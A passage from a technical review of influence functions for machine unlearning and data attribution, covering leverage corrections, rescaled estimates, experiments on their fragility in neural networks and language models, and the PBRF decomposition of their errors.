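where the rows of X_F are the removed inputs, r lists their prediction errors and I is the identity matrix. The k × k matrix K has the entry xᵢᵀH_D⁻¹xⱼ for each pair of removed examples. Its diagonal holds their leverages, and its off-diagonal entries link one removed example to another. Izzo and colleagues use the same entries to calculate what the retrained model would predict for the removed examples, without retraining it.

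The influence function leaves out the factor (I − K)⁻¹. For one removed example, this factor is a number, so the influence step has the right direction but the wrong length. For several, it is a matrix, which can change the step's direction as well as its length. For a and b, K has 2/3 on its diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere, so I − K has no inverse. This agrees with the earlier finding that c alone doesn't determine a unique retrained model.

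The interaction is strongest among near-duplicates. If the forget set consists of k copies of one example, each with leverage h, the correct step is the influence step divided by 1 − kh. Suppose there are ten copies of a photograph, each with a leverage of 0.05. Removing one copy requires increasing the influence step by about 5%, because the other nine still constrain the parameters. Removing all ten requires doubling it. Koh and colleagues prove the same formula for the Newton step in logistic regression and similar classifiers, where an example's leverage also includes the second derivative of its loss.

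### How well influence functions predict group effects

Koh and colleagues tested how much these errors matter on real data. They trained logistic regressions with weight decay on five data sets covering hospital readmission, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and text about chemicals and diseases. For each data set, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model leaving out one group at a time.

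The removed groups were chosen to make the influence function as inaccurate as possible. Some groups contained examples with similar features or gradients, and others contained examples with a large predicted effect on the same test point. Random groups, with or without a shared class, served as a comparison. The outcomes were the change in a test prediction, the change in a test loss and the increase in loss on the removed examples.

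The influence function ranked the groups well. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was between 0.89 and 0.99. It was also high for groups that arose naturally, at 1 when each group was the examples labelled by one hand-written rule and between 0.77 and 0.86 when each group was the sentences written by one crowdworker.

The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate. They were usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. Koh and colleagues plot predicted against actual effects but don't report an average shortfall. They describe the absolute and relative errors as potentially large. A company could use such estimates to decide which data source matters most, but not to decide safely how far to move the parameters.

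The Newton step matched the actual effects closely on most of the data sets, with somewhat larger errors for hospital readmission. It differs from the influence estimate only in that its Hessian leaves out the removed examples, so most of the influence estimate's shortfall must come from keeping those examples in the Hessian.

Koh and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the rankings were good. For the loss on removed examples, they prove that the influence estimate is at most the Newton estimate, apart from higher-order terms. They also prove an upper bound on the ratio between the two, but it exceeds 5,000 when the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 100 times the strength of the weight decay. The measured effects followed a much tighter curve than this bound requires. No such bound holds in general for test predictions, and they constructed data on which the two estimates have opposite signs.

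### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose correcting each example by its own leverage and adding up the results. The rescaled estimate for a forget set is

θ* + Σ H_(D∖i)⁻¹gᵢ

where the sum runs over the forgotten examples, gᵢ is the gradient of example i, and H_(D∖i) is the Hessian with only that example removed. In logistic regression, each term is the ordinary influence step divided by 1 − hᵢ, with

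hᵢ = ŷᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ)·xᵢᵀH_D⁻¹xᵢ

where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability. This takes one extra matrix-vector product per example and no new inverse.

The method stays additive because an example's term doesn't depend on which other examples are removed with it. The group of a given size with the largest predicted effect is therefore easy to find, because it consists of the examples with the highest individual scores.

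Because the method is additive, it also ignores the off-diagonal entries of K. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.05 each, the rescaled estimate covers 53% of the correct step, compared with 50% for the ordinary influence function. When a and b are removed from the three-point example, the rescaled estimate overshoots as described above, while the ordinary influence function happens to do better, leaving θ₂ at −1/3.

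Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method with logistic regression on data sets where leverage should matter. They represented the spam messages by word counts and all the other data by features from pretrained networks. They compared the estimates on the first five data sets below and used the film reviews to study the effect of the number of examples.

| Data | Parameters, d | Training examples, n | d/n |
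|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds, natural or artificial | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Cats and dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Cars and trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Spam | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| Film reviews | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, choosing them at random, by similarity or by predicted influence. They report the errors only as scatter plots, with no average percentage. In the plots, the rescaled estimates lie close to both the Newton estimates and the results of retraining, while ordinary influence estimates are usually too small. The rescaled estimates were visibly imperfect for the sounds and for the smallest samples of film reviews.

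The two methods agreed when examples greatly outnumbered parameters or when weight decay was strong, both of which keep leverage low. With fewer film reviews or weaker weight decay, the ordinary influence function became much less accurate.

Leverage also helps explain the rankings that puzzled Koh and colleagues. If all examples have similar leverage, the influence function underestimates every effect by about the same factor, so the order stays the same, but it can change if leverage varies. In the cats and dogs data, the relationship between influence estimates and actual effects depended on how Rubinstein and Hopkins chose the examples, and even the ranking was unreliable.

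Another experiment added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training data and estimated how removing the copy would change the model's score for that image. The influence function tended to underestimate the change. Someone searching for poisoned data by predicted effect could therefore overlook the examples that distort the model most.

Their theory bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step when the inputs of different examples point in nearly perpendicular directions. For least squares with Gaussian inputs, an informal calculation puts the gap at about k√d/n of the largest effect that removing k examples could have. With 10,000 examples and 100 parameters, that is about 1% for ten removals and 10% for 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The calculation doesn't cover duplicates, whose inputs point in the same direction.

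### How the errors grow with the number of removals

The Newton step is exact in linear regression but not in logistic regression, so a fair comparison with influence functions there needs the size of both methods' errors. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, work out both errors for logistic regression without weight decay, with independent examples and standard Gaussian inputs. They assume that the best parameter vector has a fixed length and that k and d are both far below √n.

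The rate for the Newton step follows from four estimates:

- Each removed gradient has a length of about √d. For a random forget set, the directions are largely unrelated, so k gradients add up to a length of about √(kd).
- The inverse Hessian divides this by about n, which gives a step of length √(kd)/n.
- The Hessian changes along the step by about n times the step's length. This leaves a gradient residual of about n·(√(kd)/n)², or kd/n.
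- Dividing by n again gives a distance to the retrained model of about kd/n².

An adversary who chooses the forget set can pick examples whose gradients line up, which adds about k to the length of their sum. The worst-case error is then of order (kd + k²)/n². Rubinstein and Hopkins prove upper and lower bounds that match these rates up to logarithmic factors.

The average gap between the Newton and influence updates is of order √(kd)·(k + d)/n². As a share of the step, that is (k + d)/n. The d/n part is the average leverage, and the k/n part reflects the fraction of the data, and so of the curvature, that the removal takes away. With a million examples and 100 parameters, the formulas give the following values, leaving out constants and logarithms:

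| Random removals, k | Length of the step | Newton-step error | Gap between the updates | Gap as a share of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01% |
| 10 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.011% |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.02% |

For a single removal, the gap between the two estimates is about ten times the Newton step's error, so nearly all of the influence function's error comes from the outdated Hessian. At 100 removals, the gap and the Newton step's error are of similar size, and the constants omitted from the rates could decide which estimate is better. In the worst case, the gap is of order (k² + √k·d^(3/2))/n². With k = d = 100, this equals the worst-case Newton error, so the rates show a clear advantage for the Newton step only when parameters greatly outnumber removals.

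The last column is a reason for caution, because in the range the theorem covers, the influence function is already so accurate that choosing the Newton step would hardly matter. The large errors in the experiments occurred when d or k was a sizeable fraction of n. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the average rates still hold there, as long as k and d stay below some fixed fraction of n. Their simulation with 65,536 examples and 512 parameters gives the conjecture some support, since the Newton step was still substantially more accurate than the influence function with d at twice √n.

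The k/n part of the gap arises because each term in the rescaled method accounts for the curvature of only one example, while a large random removal multiplies the whole Hessian by about (n − k)/n. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the rescaled step by n/(n − k), which makes it about 5% longer when 5% of the data is removed and a third longer when 25% is removed. The estimate is still additive for a fixed k, and its average gap to the Newton step falls to order kd/n², the same order as the Newton step's own error. In the simulation and on film reviews, this version was substantially more accurate than the original rescaled method.

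Earlier bounds couldn't explain why the Newton step works so well. Like the worst-case bound of Guo and colleagues, they rely on weight decay to guarantee a minimum curvature everywhere, and they grow with the inverse cube of its strength. If the weight-decay penalty per example is about d/n, a common choice for good predictions, they are of order k²n/d². For n = 10⁶ examples, d = 100 parameters and k = 100 removals, that is 10⁶, compared with 10⁻⁸ for the new rate.

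The new theorem requires enough curvature only near the point where the Newton step ends. Suppose the gradient residual there is at most G, and the curvature is at least c in every direction within a distance r of that point. If G/c is less than r, a local minimum of the retained loss lies within G/c of the point. For a convex loss, this minimum is the retrained model. For a non-convex loss, the local minimum still exists, but retraining might end somewhere else.

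An influence estimate can thus be far too small even when the loss is convex and the Hessian is exact. If an estimate is too small for a neural network, non-convexity is only one possible cause. High leverage is another, because networks often have more parameters than training examples, and even a convex model with weak weight decay would have high leverage in that case.

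## Experiments that found influence estimates fragile in neural networks

In early tests of influence functions, Koh and Liang got good results with logistic regression and with a small convolutional network, an image classifier that applies the same filters across the whole picture, which had only about 2,600 parameters. In a paper posted in 2020 and published in 2021, Basu and colleagues tested a wider range of networks and found that the estimates were often poor in deep or wide ones. Later researchers have tried to explain this result. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) divides the gap between estimates and retraining into several sources of error, while others doubt that retraining was a fair test.

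### A network small enough for the exact Hessian

Basu and colleagues began with the Iris data set, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. Their first network had one hidden layer, a layer of intermediate values between input and output, with five units. It was small enough for them to compute the Hessian and invert it exactly, so errors in the estimates couldn't come from an approximate inverse.

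They trained the network for 60,000 steps, using all the training data at each step. To find the true effect of removing a flower, they dropped it from the data and trained for another 7,500 steps from the trained parameters. This warm-start retraining takes much less computation than starting from scratch. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss for the test flower with the highest loss. The correlation covered only the top 16.6% of training points, which is at most 25 flowers.

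The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, meaning that at least one eigenvalue was zero, so inverting it required adding damping of 0.001. The influence function's estimate of the length of the parameter change was also much less accurate in the network without weight decay.

Wider and deeper networks gave worse estimates. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer widened from 8 to 50 units. It also fell considerably as the depth increased to eight layers, and the estimated parameter changes were especially inaccurate beyond five layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth.

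### Larger image classifiers

The next test used the same 2,600-parameter network as Koh and Liang, trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits. Basu and colleagues chose several test images with high losses and retrained the network without each of the 100 most influential training images in turn. With weight decay, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. It was much lower for training images around the 30th percentile of influence, whose scores differ so little that small errors can change their order. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for both groups. Increasing weight decay beyond 0.01 also lowered the correlations.

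They then compared six architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. LeNet is an early convolutional network, here with 44,000 parameters, and the VGG and ResNet networks are deeper. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and measured the effect of removing each of the 40 most influential training images. The table shows the Spearman correlations, with weight decay of 0.001 except where marked "no decay".

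| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
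| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The decline from the small network to ResNet-50 on MNIST is large, but many of the smaller differences may be noise. With 40 training images, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty. Most of the correlations for the deeper networks on MNIST are smaller than that.

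On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks did better without weight decay on the highest-loss image, which complicates the case for using it. Basu and colleagues claim only that weight decay matters for certain architectures and data sets, and suspect that each network needs its own setting. They attribute the better results on CIFAR-10 to the networks being less over-parameterised for that data, so that they have less spare capacity.

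On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a test of ResNet-18 with several test images gave a Spearman correlation of 0.11. The largest experiment used ResNet-50, with 25.5 million parameters, on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. Basu and colleagues picked two test images at random and retrained without each of the 50 most influential training images, for about 5% of the original training time. For both test images, the Spearman and Pearson correlations were below 0.15. (The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.)

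However, the retraining results on ImageNet were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training for the same length of time without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes like these can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples for a larger effect, but in their preliminary tests, the correlations for ResNet-18 were still only 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100.

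### Which causes the experiments isolate

Basu and colleagues propose several causes for the poor estimates, but their experiments isolate only some of them. Their clearest result is that error from approximating the inverse Hessian can't explain most of the decline on Iris. They calculated estimates for the same networks with both the exact inverse and the random-sampling method that Koh and Liang used, and the exact inverse improved the correlation only slightly. Approximation error may matter more in ResNet-50, where nobody could compute an exact inverse for comparison.

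Changing the test image while keeping the network the same also changed the correlation, but the experiment doesn't explain why. The weight-decay experiments are harder to interpret. In one deep network, increasing weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 improved the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72 and substantially reduced the curvature. But weight decay also changes the trained parameters and can make a singular Hessian invertible, so the lower curvature may not have caused the improvement.

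Basu and colleagues suggest that high curvature makes the Taylor approximation less accurate. Their evidence is that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and the error both rise with network depth, which is only a correlation. The explanation is also doubtful in theory, because the error of a quadratic approximation depends on how much the Hessian changes along the step, not on how large it is. Large eigenvalues may accompany a rapidly changing Hessian in deep networks, but the experiments didn't measure that change.

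The experiments measured the Taylor error by comparing the lengths of the estimated and actual parameter changes, but this comparison also includes every other source of error, such as damping, leverage and retraining that stops short of a minimum. It confirms that the influence function does not accurately predict the retrained parameters, without identifying why.

Noisy retraining is a plausible cause on ImageNet but a less likely one on Iris, where each training step used all the data rather than random batches. Basu and colleagues also compared warm-start retraining with retraining from scratch and found that both gave similar parameters and correlations. This supports their use of warm starts in those networks, but not necessarily in larger ones.

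### A challenge to the validation procedure

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that the validation procedure may cause much of the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attribute the disagreement with the original study to its lack of statistical tests. Weight decay still helped, and Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single value, gave the best estimates.

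Repeating the experiment was an improvement, since a lucky or unlucky initialization could skew results from one network of each size. But the new experiment differed from the old one in ways that could hide an effect of depth. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only for that layer's parameters. In an ordinary classifier, the loss is convex in the last layer's parameters when the other layers stay fixed, so this removes the non-convexity that makes deep networks difficult. In their depth experiment, every hidden layer had five units, so the last layer was the same size in every network. They chose the 40 training flowers with the highest losses, whereas the original experiment used the most influential ones. Their result therefore suggests that depth may not matter much for last-layer influence on Iris, but it doesn't refute the finding for whole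 networks.

The paper's evidence on curvature is unclear. The text reports that the largest eigenvalue rose significantly with width and depth, which would mean that curvature can increase without making the estimates worse, but a figure caption reports no significant difference.

The two studies agree on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Epifano and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST. Performance fell sharply as the number of parameters rose, and the Bayesian networks no longer had an advantage.

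They also criticise the Spearman correlation, showing two cases where it is about 0.85, one on Iris and one on MNIST. On Iris, the estimates follow the actual changes closely apart from their scale, but on MNIST they deviate substantially. As in the group-removal tests of Koh and colleagues, a high rank correlation can hide large errors, but a low one still means the estimates rank the examples wrongly.

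Their objection to warm-start retraining is more serious. The test loss they tracked during retraining settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST. They interpret the jumps as the network leaving the minimum where training ended. The influence function describes a small movement from that minimum, so retraining that ends near a different one measures something else. They conclude that the existing tests can't show that influence functions are uninformative, but they couldn't identify exactly when the procedure fails.

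### When the random seed matters more than the example

Retraining from scratch brings in more randomness than a warm start, because the initial parameters and the order of the training examples are both random. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, usually determines both. K and Søgaard (2021) asked in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* whether the true effect of removing an example stays the same when the initial parameters and the order change.

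The researchers trained small convolutional networks to tell 0 from 1 on MNIST and the letter A from B on a similar data set, CoMNIST. From each starting point, they retrained the network repeatedly, leaving out one training example each time. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the effects found in different sets of runs, and did the same for influence estimates computed with the exact inverse Hessian.

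| What changed between runs | Actual effects, MNIST | Influence estimates, MNIST | Actual effects, CoMNIST | Influence estimates, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Order of the data | 0.112 | 0.071 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Batch size | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

The effects of removing a single example and retraining barely agreed from one network to another. An influence function that perfectly predicted the effects for one network would have looked almost useless when checked against another. K and Søgaard therefore reject single-example retraining as a standard for judging these methods. They propose averaging influence scores over several trained networks and testing whether the averages can find poisoned training data. Averaging helped influence functions find the poisoned data in one data set, but they failed in the other.

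Stable scores aren't necessarily accurate. The cosine similarity between two examples' gradients, which doesn't use the Hessian, had a correlation of 0.955 between different initial parameters on MNIST, yet it was among the worst methods for finding poisoned examples. *f-INE* (2025) presents an influence score designed to account for training randomness. Its scores varied 64% less across three seeds than those of LESS, another attribution method, but that alone doesn't show that they predict the results of retraining.

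Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often the effect of one training example stands out from the noise. They used 150 training images from three MNIST classes and 500 from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they compared ten networks trained with it and ten trained without it, using the last five checkpoints of each network. For every pair of a training and a test image, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if removing the training image had no effect on average.

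With different initial parameters, the average p-value was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. When only the batches varied, it fell to 0.025 on MNIST but was still 0.487 on CIFAR-10. Estimates were noisier for larger models. In the MNIST test with varying batches, adding a third layer to the two-layer network raised the average to 0.370, and a fine-tuned vision transformer reached 0.786. Nguyen and colleagues still found some pairs with a clear and consistent effect, and they recommend using attribution methods only for those.

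Averaging over more retraining runs reduces the noise, but precise estimates require many runs. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), measuring the effect of one example to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trained models, so halving the error takes four times as many. If the effect of one example is inversely proportional to the size of the data set while the noise stays the same, detecting it in a data set ten times larger takes about a hundred times as many models.

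These results weaken the evidence that influence functions fail in large networks, because some of the disagreement could come from the retraining results. But they don't show that the estimates are good. In the MNIST experiment with varying initial parameters, Nguyen and colleagues averaged both the estimates and the actual effects over many networks, and the two still didn't correlate.

Randomness also makes it less clear what unlearning should aim for. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each trained model as a random draw from the distribution of models that the same data could produce, and define the effect of removing an example as the change in that distribution. In a small regression problem, removing one point hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs, which a comparison of averages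 would have missed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions from this framework without assuming a convex loss, so non-convexity alone doesn't make the formula meaningless.

### Tests on language models

Direct tests on language models give mixed results, partly because they measure different things. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one task, they mixed 20 examples of harmful requests and answers with harmless ones and tested whether influence functions traced the model's harmful answers to the harmful examples.

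Influence functions, estimated with the same random-sampling method Koh and Liang used, ranked a harmful example first for Llama 95% of the time when half the examples were harmful. When only 8% were harmful, this fell to 0.3%, much worse than choosing at random. A simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of the examples scored 97.7%. Influence functions also did poorly at matching examples by emotion or grammatical task, although they reached 98% for Llama when matching types of arithmetic problem.

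Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples would be those with the same label as the test case. They didn't check this by retraining without individual examples, and it may not be true. The assumption is better supported for the harmful data, at least as a group. Llama gave harmful answers to 0.48% of test requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples, compared with 90.48% after fine-tuning on the mixture of harmless and harmful ones. The harmful examples clearly caused the change, but the influence scores mostly identified other examples as the most influential.

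They suggest three reasons for the failures. One is that damping can overwhelm the Hessian, leaving an inverse that is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and so ignores the couplings between parameters. The results fit this explanation, because the random-sampling method performed almost the same as a method with no Hessian. But their argument that this happens whenever the Hessian has low rank is too general, because damping has little effect in directions where the eigenvalue is much larger than the damping constant, even if there are few such directions.

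Their second reason is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The third is that parameter changes may not reflect changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because estimating the effect on a test loss involves the direction of the parameter change as well as its length.

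In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check where a model's abilities came from. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They studied only test cases that the model trained on the full data got right and the matching model got wrong. Removing all of these sentences has a much larger effect than removing one, so this design is less vulnerable to seed noise. However, they used only one seed.

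In most combinations of pattern, method and model size, influence scores were higher on average for the removed sentences than for the rest of the corpus. The top-ranked sentences varied more in quality. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much more they supported the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect one. For the largest model, the table gives the share of the top ten sentences that contained the target pattern or fact, using the best result from the three methods they tested.

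| Target | Share of top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are" with quantifiers, as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative context | up to 51% |
| Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on Common Corpus | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

A method based on K-FAC, which approximates the curvature, was the most consistent overall, and a method with no curvature correction was the weakest. But a simple keyword search found the reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on word order in questions.

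Some of the other highly ranked sentences may also have helped the model. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive, but it could still help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". The experiment can't confirm this, because it removed only sentences with the target pattern. The facts were harder to isolate, since removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points. The models may have learned many of the facts from less direct evidence. On Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things a fact connects, such as Paris without France.

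In a test closer to the original question, researchers train many models on random halves of the data and check whether influence scores predict the models' losses. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes such a test with GPT-2 and 100 subsets of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For each test passage, the predicted loss is based on the sum of the scores of the training passages in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. Removing half the data has a large effect, but it takes the model far beyond the small changes that the influence function describes.

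*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a test of this kind with 100 fine-tuned copies of Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. A method that avoids the Hessian scored only 0.11, the best result from a wide search over settings. Avoiding the Hessian therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions, even in a very small language model.

Some researchers no longer treat influence scores as predictions of what retraining would produce. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, interprets them as estimates of how the trained model's preferences would change if a sentence were given more weight. A score could estimate that change accurately and still poorly predict what the model would have learned without the sentence, which is the prediction unlearning requires.

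## What influence estimates approximate in networks that have not converged

Neural networks break most of the assumptions behind the influence function, and each broken assumption can move its estimate further from the retrained model. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues measure these effects one at a time. They conclude that the estimates often accurately approximate what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), a set of parameters different from the retrained ones.

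### Five steps from retraining to an influence estimate

Bae and colleagues start with retraining from scratch without one example, then change the procedure in five steps until it becomes the influence calculation. Each term in their breakdown is the change in the result caused by one step.

The warm-start gap comes from retraining from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones. If the loss is strongly convex, both starting points lead to the same minimum, but a network with more parameters than examples has many minima. In the three-point example, removing both a and b leaves only c. Gradient descent from the trained parameters (2, −1) then changes only θ₂ and stops at (2, 0), while gradient descent from (0, 0) stays there. Both results fit c perfectly, but the first keeps θ₁ = 2, which the model learned from the removed points.

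The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal has the same effect as adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the loss, which penalises distance from the trained parameters θ*. Retraining with this penalty stops short of the minimum it would otherwise reach.

The non-convergence gap exists because training usually stops before the gradient is zero. Retraining from that point removes the example but also continues the unfinished training. Bae and colleagues separate these effects by replacing the training loss with one that the current parameters already minimise.

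Linearization error occurs because the influence function replaces the network and its loss with simple approximations around the current parameters. The last term, solver error, comes from approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product. Bae and colleagues call only these two terms "errors" and call the other three "gaps", because each gap is the difference between two procedures whose results someone might reasonably want to predict.

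### Which terms were largest

For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. They retrained from scratch with the original initial parameters and data order, so random seeds explain little of the result. Every procedure ran for 1.5 times as many epochs (passes through the data) as the original training. The table gives the average distance between the outputs of the two networks on either side of each step. The distances are comparable within a row, but not always between rows.

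| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical data sets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
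| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The warm-start gap was large in every network, and the non-convergence gap was large in most. The proximity gap varied much more, and in AlexNet it was smaller than the solver error. The transformer, a small language model trained for only ten epochs, was the only network with sizeable linearization and solver errors. On CIFAR-10, four convolutional networks had proximity and non-convergence gaps between 2.9 and 6.5, while their linearization and solver errors stayed below 0.1.

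The terms are distances, and the differences they measure can partly cancel, so their sum is only an upper bound on the total disagreement. The linearization errors are tiny partly because the experiment removed one example at a time. In further tests on a fully connected MNIST network, the linearization error rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more examples, and the warm-start gap grew too. Unlearning often involves groups of examples, so both are probably larger in practice than the table shows.

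In the same tests, wider networks had smaller linearization errors, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy. More damping lowered the linearization and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Depth had no strong effect, unlike in the experiments of Basu and colleagues.

### The PBRF objective

Let θˢ be the parameters where training stopped, f(θ, xᵢ) the network's output on example i, and ℓᵢ(y) the loss on that example when the output is y. The weight ε controls how much of the forgotten example to remove, and ε = 1/n removes it completely. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

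(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε·ℓ_F(f(θ, x_F)) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the outputs on the full data, the second favours a higher loss on the forgotten example, and the third penalises changes to the parameters. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence:

Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

On a plot of the loss against the output, the divergence is the height of the curve at the new output, y, above the tangent drawn at the old output, yˢ. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero if the output doesn't change.

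For squared error, the divergence is ½(y − yˢ)², which does not depend on the correct label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, minimising the divergence is equivalent to training on the network's old predicted probabilities instead of the labels. In both cases, θˢ minimises the objective when ε = 0, no matter how early training stopped.

The three-point example shows what this changes. Suppose training stops early at (1.5, −1), and we then remove a without damping.

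| Procedure | Resulting parameters | Change from (1.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on b and c | (0, 0) | (−1.5, 1) |
| Training on with and without a, adding the difference | (−0.5, 0) | (−2, 1) |
| PBRF | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−3, 1.5) |
| Influence function with H_D | (0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) |

The PBRF is the point that the step H_R⁻¹g_F reached from (1.5, −1) in the first section. That step seemed to fail there because it overshot the retrained model. The two agree because, in least squares, fully removing example a cancels its curvature in the PBRF objective and leaves H_R. The influence function again moves only a third as far.

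In the second row, the model continues training twice, once with a and once without it, and the difference between the two results is added to (1.5, −1). This isolates the effect that removing a has on a fully trained model. The PBRF change is 1.5 times as large, because the model's error on a is 1.5 at the early stopping point but only 1 at the end of training. The PBRF therefore treats the half-trained model as finished and predicts how it would respond to removing a, rather than only subtracting the effect of the unfinished training.

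### From the PBRF to the damped Gauss–Newton update

Linearizing the PBRF gives the influence formula. Let δ = θ − θˢ be the step, and let Jᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of the output on example i with respect to the parameters.

1. Replace the network with its linear approximation, f(θˢ, xᵢ) + Jᵢδ. The change in each output is then Jᵢδ.
2. Replace each loss with its second-order expansion in the output. The divergence subtracts the constant and the slope, which leaves ½(Jᵢδ)ᵀCᵢ(Jᵢδ), where Cᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output.
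3. Replace the forgotten example's loss with its slope in the parameters, g_Fᵀδ, dropping a constant.

The objective becomes

½δᵀGδ − ε·g_Fᵀδ + (λ/2)‖δ‖², where G = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ

G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Setting the slope to zero gives (G + λI)δ = ε·g_F, so the minimum is at

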